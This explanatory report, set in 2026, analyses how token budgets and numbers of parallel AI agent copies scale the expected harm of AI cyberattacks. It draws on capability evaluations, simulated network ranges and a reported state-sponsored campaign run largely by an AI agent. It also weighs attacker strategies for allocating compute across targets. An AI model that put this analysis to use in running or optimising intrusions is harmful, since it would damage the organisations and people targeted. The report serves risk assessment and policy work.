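# How inference compute and the number of AI agent copies affect the harm of AI cyberattacks

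## What does it mean to say that scale, and not only skill, determines the harm?

Until recently, the supply of skilled people limited how large a cyberattack could be. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* recounts a finding by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that Russian cyber operations against Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, once the attackers had used up the technical resources they started with. Language models ease this limit because a model that can do part of a hacker's work can do it in many places at once, for as long as someone supplies the computers. The harm therefore depends on both how good the model is and how much of it the attacker runs.

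### Tokens, agents and copies

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Processing each token takes a fairly predictable amount of arithmetic, so tokens are the usual measure of how much work a model has done. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, rather than to train it.

A token total depends on which tokens it includes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts every token the model reads or writes, including its reasoning. Most of the total is input. In the coding sessions that the testing firm Artificial Analysis replays for its hardware benchmark, an average request has about 27,000 input tokens, and the reply is often only a few hundred.

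An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line, with little or no human supervision. An instance, or copy, is one running agent with its own task and working memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a household assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and asks whether that makes one agent or eighteen. This is a hard question for a court trying to assign blame, but for measuring scale the answer is eighteen, since each copy does its own work and uses its own tokens.

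Running an extra copy of a model costs little because copies on the same hardware can share one set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Running the model doesn't change them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many users a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve with Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the chips must read them from memory at every step of generating text, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One reading can serve several hundred users at once. Each additional user only requires memory for what the model has read so far, about 280 megabytes for a text of 8,000 tokens. On these assumptions, the rack can take on roughly 870 simultaneous users before adding more stops increasing its total output. With texts of 25,000 tokens, which is closer to what agents handle, the figure drops to 130.

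Copies of an AI agent are easy to make, but they compete for the same hardware. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) shows that running more agents on the same system increases total output but slows each agent down. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if a model needs a hundred times more inference compute to do its tasks well, the same chips can work on only 1% as many tasks at once. The number of copies may still be enormous. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, projects in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the hardware used to train a leading model could run millions of instances of it.

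### Why cyber capabilities have no yield

An explosive's yield is a single number that measures its destructive power. A ton of TNT releases about 4.2 gigajoules whether it explodes in a desert or a city. Yield alone does not determine casualties, which also depend on who is nearby, but because it depends only on the weapon, two governments can use it to compare arsenals without discussing targets.

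Nothing similar exists for code, because the harm depends on the target. A program written to tamper with one make of pump controller does nothing on a bank's network but may cut off the water supply if it runs on a water utility's. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, even defines a cyber weapon by the negative effects it is meant to have on a target's systems or information.

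In *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) list the difficulty of measuring cyber capabilities among the reasons arms control has failed to take hold in cyberspace. Software is harder to count than warheads because it can be regenerated endlessly, and some of it works only against the system it was built for. They suggest that outsiders might more easily measure the attackers' skill. The harm is hard to measure even after an attack. According to the CyberPeace Institute's *Expert Meeting Harms Methodology* (2023), efforts to measure the impact of attacks have focused on the systems and organisations directly hit, although the effects can reach a whole country.

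Tokens measure effort, as hours of labour do. An attacker may use a billion tokens against a well-defended network and achieve nothing. Estimating harm from token use therefore also requires knowing how often attacks succeed and how much damage each success does to the victim.

### The claim as a formula

Suppose an attacker runs *K* copies of a model, each getting through *v* tokens an hour, for *T* hours. The total is

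$$S = K v T$$

tokens. If the attacker spends *b* tokens on each target, the campaign reaches *S/b* targets. Write *p(b)* for the chance that an attempt with that budget succeeds, and *D* for the average damage per success. The expected harm, meaning the average over many such campaigns, is then

$$H = \frac{S}{b} \times p(b) \times D$$

Suppose 100 copies of an AI agent each use 100,000 tokens an hour for 50 hours, for a total of 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens per target, they can attack 100 targets. If 2% of the attacks succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is $2 million. Using twice as many copies would double the expected harm, and so would using a better model that succeeded 4% of the time.

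Scale and skill both determine the harm because expected harm depends on the product of *S*, which reflects deployment scale, and *p*, which reflects model quality. A model that succeeds a tenth as often does the same expected harm if the attacker can run ten times as much of it. But an attacker gains nothing from running more copies of a model that has no chance against the target.

The budget *b* deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it appears twice. A bigger budget per target means fewer targets, and it also raises the chance of success on each. Rearranging the formula as

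$$H = S \times \frac{p(b)}{b} \times D$$

isolates the quantity an attacker would want to maximise, successes per token. It pays to go on adding tokens to each target for as long as 1% more tokens raises the chance of success by more than 1%. Beyond that point the tokens do more harm on somebody else.

Some targets also take a minimum number of tokens to breach. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated corporate-style attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested finished it on less than 30 million tokens. Against a hundred targets like that, the invented campaign above would have an average of only 5 million tokens for each and would fail against all of them. If the same model concentrated the same 500 million tokens on sixteen of them, it would have about 31 million for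 each and would at least have a chance.

A model's skill therefore also varies with its budget. Its score in a safety test is one point on the curve *p(b)*, measured at the budget the testers allowed. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish the whole curve, which is needed to use a formula like this one.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use a fuller version of the formula above in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimate annual damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The simpler formula assumes a single attacker and derives the number of attempts from the tokens available. They object that AI companies mostly check whether a model has crossed some capability threshold, which they consider an imperfect proxy for harm.

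Murray and colleagues built nine attack scenarios and asked how AI would change each of four risk factors. They used a panel of nine security experts for one scenario and language models playing experts to produce larger numbers of estimates. All four factors contributed to the estimated increase in risk across the scenarios, and no single one drove it, so AI added to both the quantity and the quality of attacks. This is some support for the view that scale and skill together determine harm, but the estimates are judgements rather than counts of attacks, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attempts, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed one while a quantity has no such limit, but experts still find the scale half of the formula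 harder to estimate.

### Breadth, depth and duration

"More scale" can mean quite different campaigns.

Breadth means attacking more targets with the same compute budget for each. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations, with the AI carrying out 80 to 90% of the operation. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also involved many agents. Just Security describes how an attacker could direct a system at all the banks or energy providers in a country and have its instances attack them in parallel.

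Depth means more effort on one target, a larger *b*. The security researcher Sean Heelan expects token throughput to replace the number of hackers as the limit on what a group can do. In his experiments, he allowed each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens each against a single piece of software (*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*). AISI notes that the same compute can go into one long attempt, which leaves room to explore and correct mistakes, or into several shorter ones, any of which might succeed.

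A longer attack has a larger *T*. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and took the security clearance files of millions of people. In a case like that, more time lets the intruder do more work, which is counted in *S*, and keep collecting from a network already breached, which raises *D*.

The formula also gives the same result however the hours are divided among copies. A hundred copies running for one hour use as many tokens as one copy running for a hundred hours. The first campaign may be over before anyone has read an alert, while the second gives defenders about four days to notice it. But a short campaign can't steal documents written after it ends, however many copies it uses.

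### What the formula assumes

One assumption is that attempts are independent. In practice, they tend to succeed or fail together, because copies of one model share its blind spots and many organisations run the same software. This alone doesn't change the expected number of breaches. With 100 targets and a 2% chance of breaching each, that number is two in either case. If attempts are independent, a campaign usually breaches a handful of targets, and about one campaign in eight breaches none. If all the attempts succeed or fail together, 98 campaigns in 100 breach nothing and the other two breach every target, which is more likely to cause a national emergency than a few scattered breaches.

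The average is inaccurate when one attempt changes the odds of the next. Heelan observes that a wrong move inside a live network can get an agent detected and expelled, and may expose the whole operation. A defender who has caught one copy can also warn the other targets. If so, the chance that each attempt succeeds, *p*, falls as the campaign grows, and doubling the tokens less than doubles the harm.

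The formula also uses the same *D* for every victim. An attacker who goes after the most valuable victims first will find less to take from each additional one, so the average falls as the number of victims grows. The average can also rise. Murray and colleagues allow for "target uplift", where AI lets attackers reach larger and better defended victims, in which case a better model raises *D* along with *p*. And a single breach at a company that thousands of others depend on can do more harm than the rest of a campaign combined.

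Finally, the attacker may not pay for every token, because an intruder could run models on stolen accounts or on victims' machines. Just Security raises the possibility that a very capable agent would acquire computing power for itself. *S* would then no longer be a budget fixed in advance, since each success could supply computing power for further attempts. Damage can also occur without tokens, since ordinary malicious software spreads without a language model.

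### What a rule could limit

If harm is the product of two factors, a government can try to limit either one. Limits on model quality act on *p*. The best-known rules use training compute as a stand-in for quality. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Forethought describes such thresholds as regulating dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses, and argues that inference compute undermines them. Its rule of thumb implies that a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and then given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained with 10<sup>27</sup>.

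A limit on *S* would restrict how many copies run, how fast and for how long. Someone would have to count the copies, which is difficult when the model is open-weight, because anyone can download such a model and run it on private hardware. Borghard and Lonergan doubt that states could write or enforce an agreement limiting skill, the other factor. Whether to limit *S*, *p* or both therefore depends partly on what can be enforced. It also depends on the shape of *p(b)*, because if extra tokens make a mediocre model succeed where it used to fail, a rule based only on the model will miss much of the danger.

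## How much more can one agent do when it is given more compute?

Safety testers usually give an agent a fixed number of tokens for each task, called its token budget, and stop it when it has used them up. Until late 2025, the size of this budget had little effect on scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that earlier models soon lost track of what they had done and could not recover from failures, so larger budgets mostly made tests more expensive. Newer models can make use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow, so a model's low score may only mean that the agent ran out of tokens.

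### Measuring the curve

McFadyen and colleagues analysed 71 tasks from AISI's private "capture-the-flag" suite. In each task, an agent must find a weakness in a target system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each task tests a narrow skill, and the flag makes success easy to verify. Ten models attempted the tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. When the record of a model's work grew too long for it to take in at once, a summary replaced the older part.

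The testers did not have to repeat the experiment at every budget. They let each attempt run and noted how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. Call that number κ<sub>i</sub> for attempt *i*, and treat it as infinite if the attempt failed. The success rate at budget *b* is then the share of the *N* attempts that had succeeded by that point:

$$p(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le b)$$

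The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. Suppose an agent makes five attempts, finds the flag after 1 million, 6 million and 30 million tokens in three of them, and fails in the other two. Its success rate is 20% with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, 40% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. An agent given a small budget might use tokens more sparingly, so this method may understate what it could do at the low end of the curve.

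AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. All ten models' success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds on what the models can do with more compute.

When the success rate rises less than proportionally with tokens, attackers can expect more successes if they spread their tokens over many targets. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. An attacker with 50 million tokens could make one attempt with a 30% chance of success, or 25 attempts on different targets with a 5% chance each, for an average of 1.25 successes. Large budgets therefore matter most to an attacker who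 wants one particular victim. But the 5% is an average over easy and hard targets, and the model may have no chance against the hard ones with only 2 million tokens.

Irregular, a security firm that worked with AISI on the study, proposes tracking the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult tasks, this cost first fell as the token budget for each attempt grew, because very short attempts almost never work. It later rose because the extra tokens increasingly went to attempts that had already gone wrong. The cost per success is lowest at the budget that produces the most successes per token.

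### How the budget changes the length of task

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would take, at which the model has an 80% chance of succeeding. To estimate it, AISI judges how long each of its tasks would take an expert and fits a curve to the model's success rate as the tasks get longer. AISI has timed people on just over a third of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

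AISI found that by mid-2026 the leading models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. If the trend were 60% steeper, it would double about every three months.

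The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens. This result is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at the same budget, and suggests that the suite is too easy to measure the best models precisely. AISI still uses the small budget for its long-running trend because, without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that it cannot calculate a horizon.

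Longer tasks also need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI compared expert time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If *h* is the expert's time in hours and *c* the tokens needed for a one-hour task, the minimum budget is

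$$b_{\min} = c\,h^{\alpha}$$

where α is the exponent. Take The Last Ones, the simulated attack with 20 hours of expert work and a minimum of 30 million tokens. If α is 1, tokens grow in proportion to time, so an hour of expert work costs 1.5 million tokens and a 40-hour week costs 60 million. If α is 0.7, a 20-hour task costs only about eight times as much as a one-hour task. An hour then costs 3.7 million tokens and a week 49 million. On either assumption, a budget of 2.5 million would cut agents off somewhere between half an hour and two hours into the expert's work.

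AISI's other figures imply that token use rises more steeply with task length than the published exponent indicates. By its rule of thumb, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task and billions on a week's work. Going from a minute to an hour multiplies the time by 60 and the tokens by about a thousand, which implies an exponent of about 1.7. The time horizons also suggest a steeper relationship, since twenty times the token budget lengthened the horizon only sevenfold. The published exponent would fit these figures better if it described how task length grows with tokens, in which case doubling the length of a task would take between 2 and 2.7 times as many tokens.

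This uncertainty is large for long operations, because a week of expert work could require tens of millions of tokens or several billion. In MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks, which falls between the two estimates.

### Results on simulated networks

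Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order. To test full intrusions safely, AISI builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first surveying a company's network to taking complete control of it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

On The Last Ones, one of these ranges, a tenfold increase in the token budget added about three-quarters as many steps as eighteen months of progress in models. AISI found that with 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8, a gain of about eight. With up to 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about six more, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.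 An operator needs no particular skill to give an agent more tokens.

The table shows how many attempts reached the end of each range. On the first two ranges, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
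| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

By July 2026 the best models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, were close to finishing The Last Ones routinely, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, so AISI had to build harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's two newest models solved it in every run that was not cut short, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes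 All 12 Tests* (2026).

These ranges are still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Zero Energy's network is smaller than a typical corporate one and had no security team on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results.

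The newest models still fail more often than they succeed against real software. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges built on current software and hardware, with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Open-weight models have also become more capable, but they still trail the leading closed models by several months. The Chinese developer Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new cyber ranges, although neither model finished the hardest one.

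### Where extra tokens achieve little

Some models gain almost nothing from a larger token budget. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that government bodies from Britain, the EU and Australia ran on two open models, called E and F. One of the tests was Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. Doubling Model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate, even though it had used up the lower limit in about 81% of its failed attempts.

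Even on a logarithmic curve, a single doubling would be expected to add little. The stronger evidence is that both models' gains had tailed off before 1 million tokens. The transcripts help explain why, because they show both models failing in ways that a larger budget does not fix. In the runs with the original settings, Model E produced nearly the same reasoning twice in a row in 55% of the attempts analysed, and took exactly the same action at least three times in a row in 29%. Model F usually gave up long before its tokens ran out.

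An agent given more compute may spend it refining a bad plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes agents that were assigned to improve other AI models through further training. On a test of school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the agent's token budget, and the remaining roughly 11 million tokens added 2.1 percentage points. On harder tests, scores levelled off because the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy when they needed a different one.

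*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares longer runs with the simplest alternative, making several independent attempts and keeping the best. It measures quality on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. The best of ten independent attempts beats a single attempt at those odds, so independent attempts gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. Agents working in one long run improved faster than this at first and more slowly later, but were still improving at 100 million tokens.

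Keeping the best of several attempts requires a way to identify it. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on a broad mix of tasks and found that performance eventually stopped improving as runs got longer. More attempts also helped less than they could have, because the agents could not reliably identify their own correct answers.

The same difficulty explains why larger budgets help little in some fields. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained 0.3 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert academic questions, retrying added 25 percentage points when models were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Without such feedback, an agent may abandon a correct answer or settle on a wrong one.

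Hacking provides a good deal of feedback, such as whether a password works, which is a reason to expect compute budgets to matter more for cyberattacks than for medical advice. AISI's tests were somewhat easier than real attacks in this respect, because AISI told the models when they had completed a task and, on the early ranges, did not penalise them for setting off alarms. An intruder in a real network often can't tell whether anyone has noticed it, and exploring further may expose it.

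### Why newer models gain more

McFadyen and colleagues separate the improvement between model generations into three parts. Newer models can solve tasks that older ones never solved (reach), they solve a given task more consistently (reliability), and they sometimes need fewer tokens (efficiency). Reach improved on all six sets of tasks they analysed and reliability on five. Efficiency improved on four, including the cyber tasks, but the gains were less consistent and contributed less to the overall improvement. Newer models are better mainly because they can keep making progress for longer.

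A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent makes useful progress until it goes wrong in a way it can't recover from, and that this happens at random, after *m* million tokens on average. On a budget of *b* million, the average number of useful tokens is

$$U = m\left(1 - e^{-b/m}\right)$$

million. Compare an older model that goes irrecoverably wrong after 5 million tokens on average with a newer one that lasts 100 million. On a budget of 2.5 million, the older model gets 2.0 million useful tokens and the newer one 2.5 million, so a test at that budget would make them look similar. On 50 million tokens, the older model gets 5 million and the newer one 39 million. No budget, however large, would get the older model past an average of 5 million.

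AISI's results roughly follow this pattern, though real agents are messier. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving after completing only a small part of the range, while newer models such as Opus 4.6 were still improving at 100 million tokens. The newer version of Mythos Preview also levelled off, but by then it had completed so many steps that it had little left to gain. So extra compute helps most when a model can make progress on a task but can't yet finish it easily.

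AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An attacker would therefore not always do best with the latest model, though on long operations it performs much better on average.

### Quality as the ability to use compute

Within a single long attack, extra tokens can make up for a weaker model only if it is still making more progress as it gets more tokens, as Opus 4.6 was at 100 million. They can't help a model like Sonnet 4.5 or Model E, which has stopped making progress. The formula for expected harm treated skill and scale as two factors that an attacker could trade against each other, but a model's skill at hacking depends partly on how well it turns more compute into more progress. Its skill therefore can't be described without saying how much compute it has.

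Two models that score about the same at 2.5 million tokens may therefore differ enormously at 50 million, and the gap will be widest for the attackers with the most compute. Conversely, limiting an agent to a small budget reduces a strong model's useful work much more than a weak one's. In the example above, cutting the budget from 50 million to 2.5 million tokens reduces the newer model's useful work by 94% and the older one's by 61%. A model's rating also becomes less accurate after the test, even if nobody changes the model, because as tokens get cheaper, more attackers can afford larger budgets than the testers tried.

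## What do more copies running in parallel add?

If an attacker has more compute than one agent can use well, they can run more copies. The simplest plan is to have all the copies attack the same target without communicating and hope that one gets in.

### Many attempts at one target

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. All *N* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

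$$P_N = 1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 give 95%. One success is usually enough, so under this assumption enough copies can make up for almost any lack of skill. But the number of copies needed rises as the chance of success per attempt falls, and that chance can be tiny when an attacker must get through several defences in a row, as in Andrew Lohn's model of layered defence.

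AI models can have low success rates on real software. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel using OpenAI's o3 model without agent software. In a related test, o3 found an already known Linux flaw in 8 of 100 runs, according to a social media post on Intruder's *CVE 2025 37899* page. At that rate, 28 runs would have a 90% chance of finding the flaw at least once.

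Anthropic gave its models five attempts at exploiting each of 50 known flaws in Firefox, with some of the browser's protections removed. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of the 250 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 181. By the formula, 160 attempts with Opus 4.6 would be as likely to produce at least one success as one attempt with Mythos Preview. But this assumes that Opus 4.6 had the same 0.8% chance against every flaw. If both its successes came from one easy flaw, 160 attempts at any of the others might all fail.

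### When the copies fail alike

Suppose half of all targets are impossible for a model, and it has a 2% chance per attempt against the rest. Its average chance per attempt is 1%, but many attempts achieve much less than they would if every target had a 1% chance, because half the targets remain impossible however many times the model tries.

| Attempts per target | Targets breached if all have *p* = 1% | Targets breached if half have *p* = 2% and half are impossible |
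|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

In the second case, the chance of success never exceeds 50%, however many copies run. The two cases give almost the same results after ten attempts, so a safety test with only a few attempts per task could not distinguish them. An attacker who has failed 100 times at one target in the second case can infer an 88% chance that the target is impossible and that further copies would be wasted on it.

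Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that whenever problems differ in difficulty, repeated attempts solve fewer of them than the formula predicts from the average *p*, and that the share solved can never exceed the share the model is able to solve at all. They checked this against logs that Brown and colleagues released in 2024, with up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. A small Llama model from Meta got competition mathematics problems right in 27% of attempts. The formula predicts that it would solve 98% of the problems after 13 attempts and practically all of them after 100, but 2% remained unsolved after 10,000.

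Progress slows because the easy problems are solved first. Bay and Yearick show that, under one common model of how difficulty varies across problems, the unsolved share eventually shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where *N* is the number of attempts and α is smaller when there are more very hard problems. If α were one half, each halving of the unsolved share would take four times as many attempts.

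Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Two copies may try different things because a model generates text partly at random, but neither can use a technique that the model doesn't know. In another set of logs, with 256 attempts at each problem in each of five sessions, the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. Failures clustered on the same problems because those problems were hard every time.

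Adding a different model helps less than that model's own success rate suggests, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared nine models on 193 puzzles. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 28% of all the puzzles, but 73% of those that GPT-6.1 failed. None of the nine models solved 8.8% of the puzzles. The most useful addition to GPT-6.1 was the older Opus 4.8, which solved 18 puzzles that GPT-6.1 had failed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to give the same wrong answer if they come from the same developer or are more accurate. An attacker who combines the best models may therefore gain less variety than one who includes a weaker model.

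How much a mixture of models can achieve depends on how many problems all of them fail. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 17 models all failed the same 5% or so of a set of mathematics problems, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model.

Changing the problem slightly may help more than changing the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave 18 models several versions of each question. Fifteen failed the same version of one spatial puzzle but rarely failed its other three versions. People find these questions easy, so the failures were often slips rather than gaps in knowledge. None of these comparisons involved breaking into networks, where the overlap between failures could be larger or smaller.

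### More targets or more effort on each

An attacker can also give each copy a different target. The harm formula shows when this is better than spending more on each one. Take an attacker with 100 billion tokens and these invented success rates:

| | Broad campaign | Deep campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per target | 10 million | 100 million |
| Targets attacked | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 30% |
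| Expected breaches | 500 | 300 |
| Tokens per breach | 200 million | 333 million |

The broad campaign breaches more targets because ten times the tokens raise the chance of success only sixfold. The deep campaign would do as much total damage if its success rate were 50%, or if each of its breaches did 1.67 times as much damage as a breach in the broad campaign. Its breaches could be that much more damaging if the extra effort got the attacker into better defended organisations with more to lose.

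Depth also becomes more attractive when targets are scarce. If only 500 organisations were worth attacking, the broad campaign would use 5 billion tokens and breach 25 of them, while the deep one would use 50 billion and breach 150. The attacker has tokens to spare in both cases, so the number of tokens used per breach no longer matters much. An attacker should therefore tend to go deep if it would run out of worthwhile targets before compute, and broad otherwise.

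An attacker can spend 100 million tokens on one long attempt at a target or on ten separate attempts of 10 million tokens each. Which is better depends on whether short attempts fail through bad luck or because the job needs more tokens. If the long attempt has a 30% chance of success and each short one has a 5% chance, ten short attempts are better as long as they are independent, because at least one would succeed 40% of the time. But suppose three-quarters of targets are impossible on 10 million tokens and each short attempt has a 20% chance against the rest. The average chance per short attempt is still 5%, but ten of them now succeed against only 22% of targets, so the long attempt is better.

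### Copies that work together

Isolated copies repeat one another's mistakes and can't use one another's discoveries. If copies communicate, one copy's discovery can raise the others' chance of success, so a team may solve problems that no number of isolated copies could solve.

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with isolated agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely solves these games. Agents in a team had no assigned roles and shared a log of what they had tried and found. The study ran 64 single-agent trials and 20 trials of each team size on each of 25 games. Teams of five solved 8.0% of games on average, compared with 2.2% for the best of five isolated agents. Matching the team would have taken 33 isolated agents and 4.9 times as many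 tokens.

All 64 single agents failed at one game, but teams of five solved it in 65% of trials. The repeated-attempts formula would have predicted no successes, because the success rate estimated from the single agents was zero. However, teams of five solved only four of the 25 games even once, and a team used nearly twice as many tokens as five isolated agents.

Anthropic ran a larger experiment on finding security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. According to PentesterLab (2026), 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects, each with its own machine and access to a shared forum. They specialised, shared tools and checked one another's findings. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also had a shared channel.

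Anthropic reports that the team of agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The team found almost 13 times as many flaws with about four times the tokens. But roughly half of the flaws the team found were outside the core code that the isolated agents were told to search. Within that code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to choose where to search, which the isolated agents could also have been given. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, so the isolated agents found nine that the team missed.

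Cooperation made no measurable difference in a test closer to a real intrusion. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated company network with 15 machines and 27 hidden flags. It compared one agent working alone, a main agent that launched isolated helpers, and a main agent whose helpers could communicate. Each arrangement captured 14 flags in about eight hours, excluding five that the communicating team got by looking up published solutions.

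The older Opus 4.5 captured at most eight flags and a small specialised model captured only one, so the choice of model mattered more than the number of copies. But these figures are from the best runs, and technical failures cut short eight of the ten single-agent runs with Opus 4.5. A test this small could easily miss a moderate benefit from agents working together.

### How large a team should be

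Cooperating copies may all adopt the same idea, which makes a very large team less useful than several small ones. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of using 100 agents for 12 hours each. The agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, on 12 tasks ranging from formal mathematics to exploiting an old browser flaw.

A hundred isolated agents were usually little better than 50, which achieved 81% to 100% of the same improvement. Ten teams of ten did better than 100 isolated agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and better than a single team of 100 on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. On those four tasks, scores fell when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100. However, Wang and colleagues did only one to five runs at each of the larger sizes, and the forum's index left out older posts that agents had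 already read, which may have handicapped the biggest teams.

A simple model explains the advantage of small teams. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* independent tries is

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where *a<sub>N</sub>* is the expected highest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so each further try adds less.

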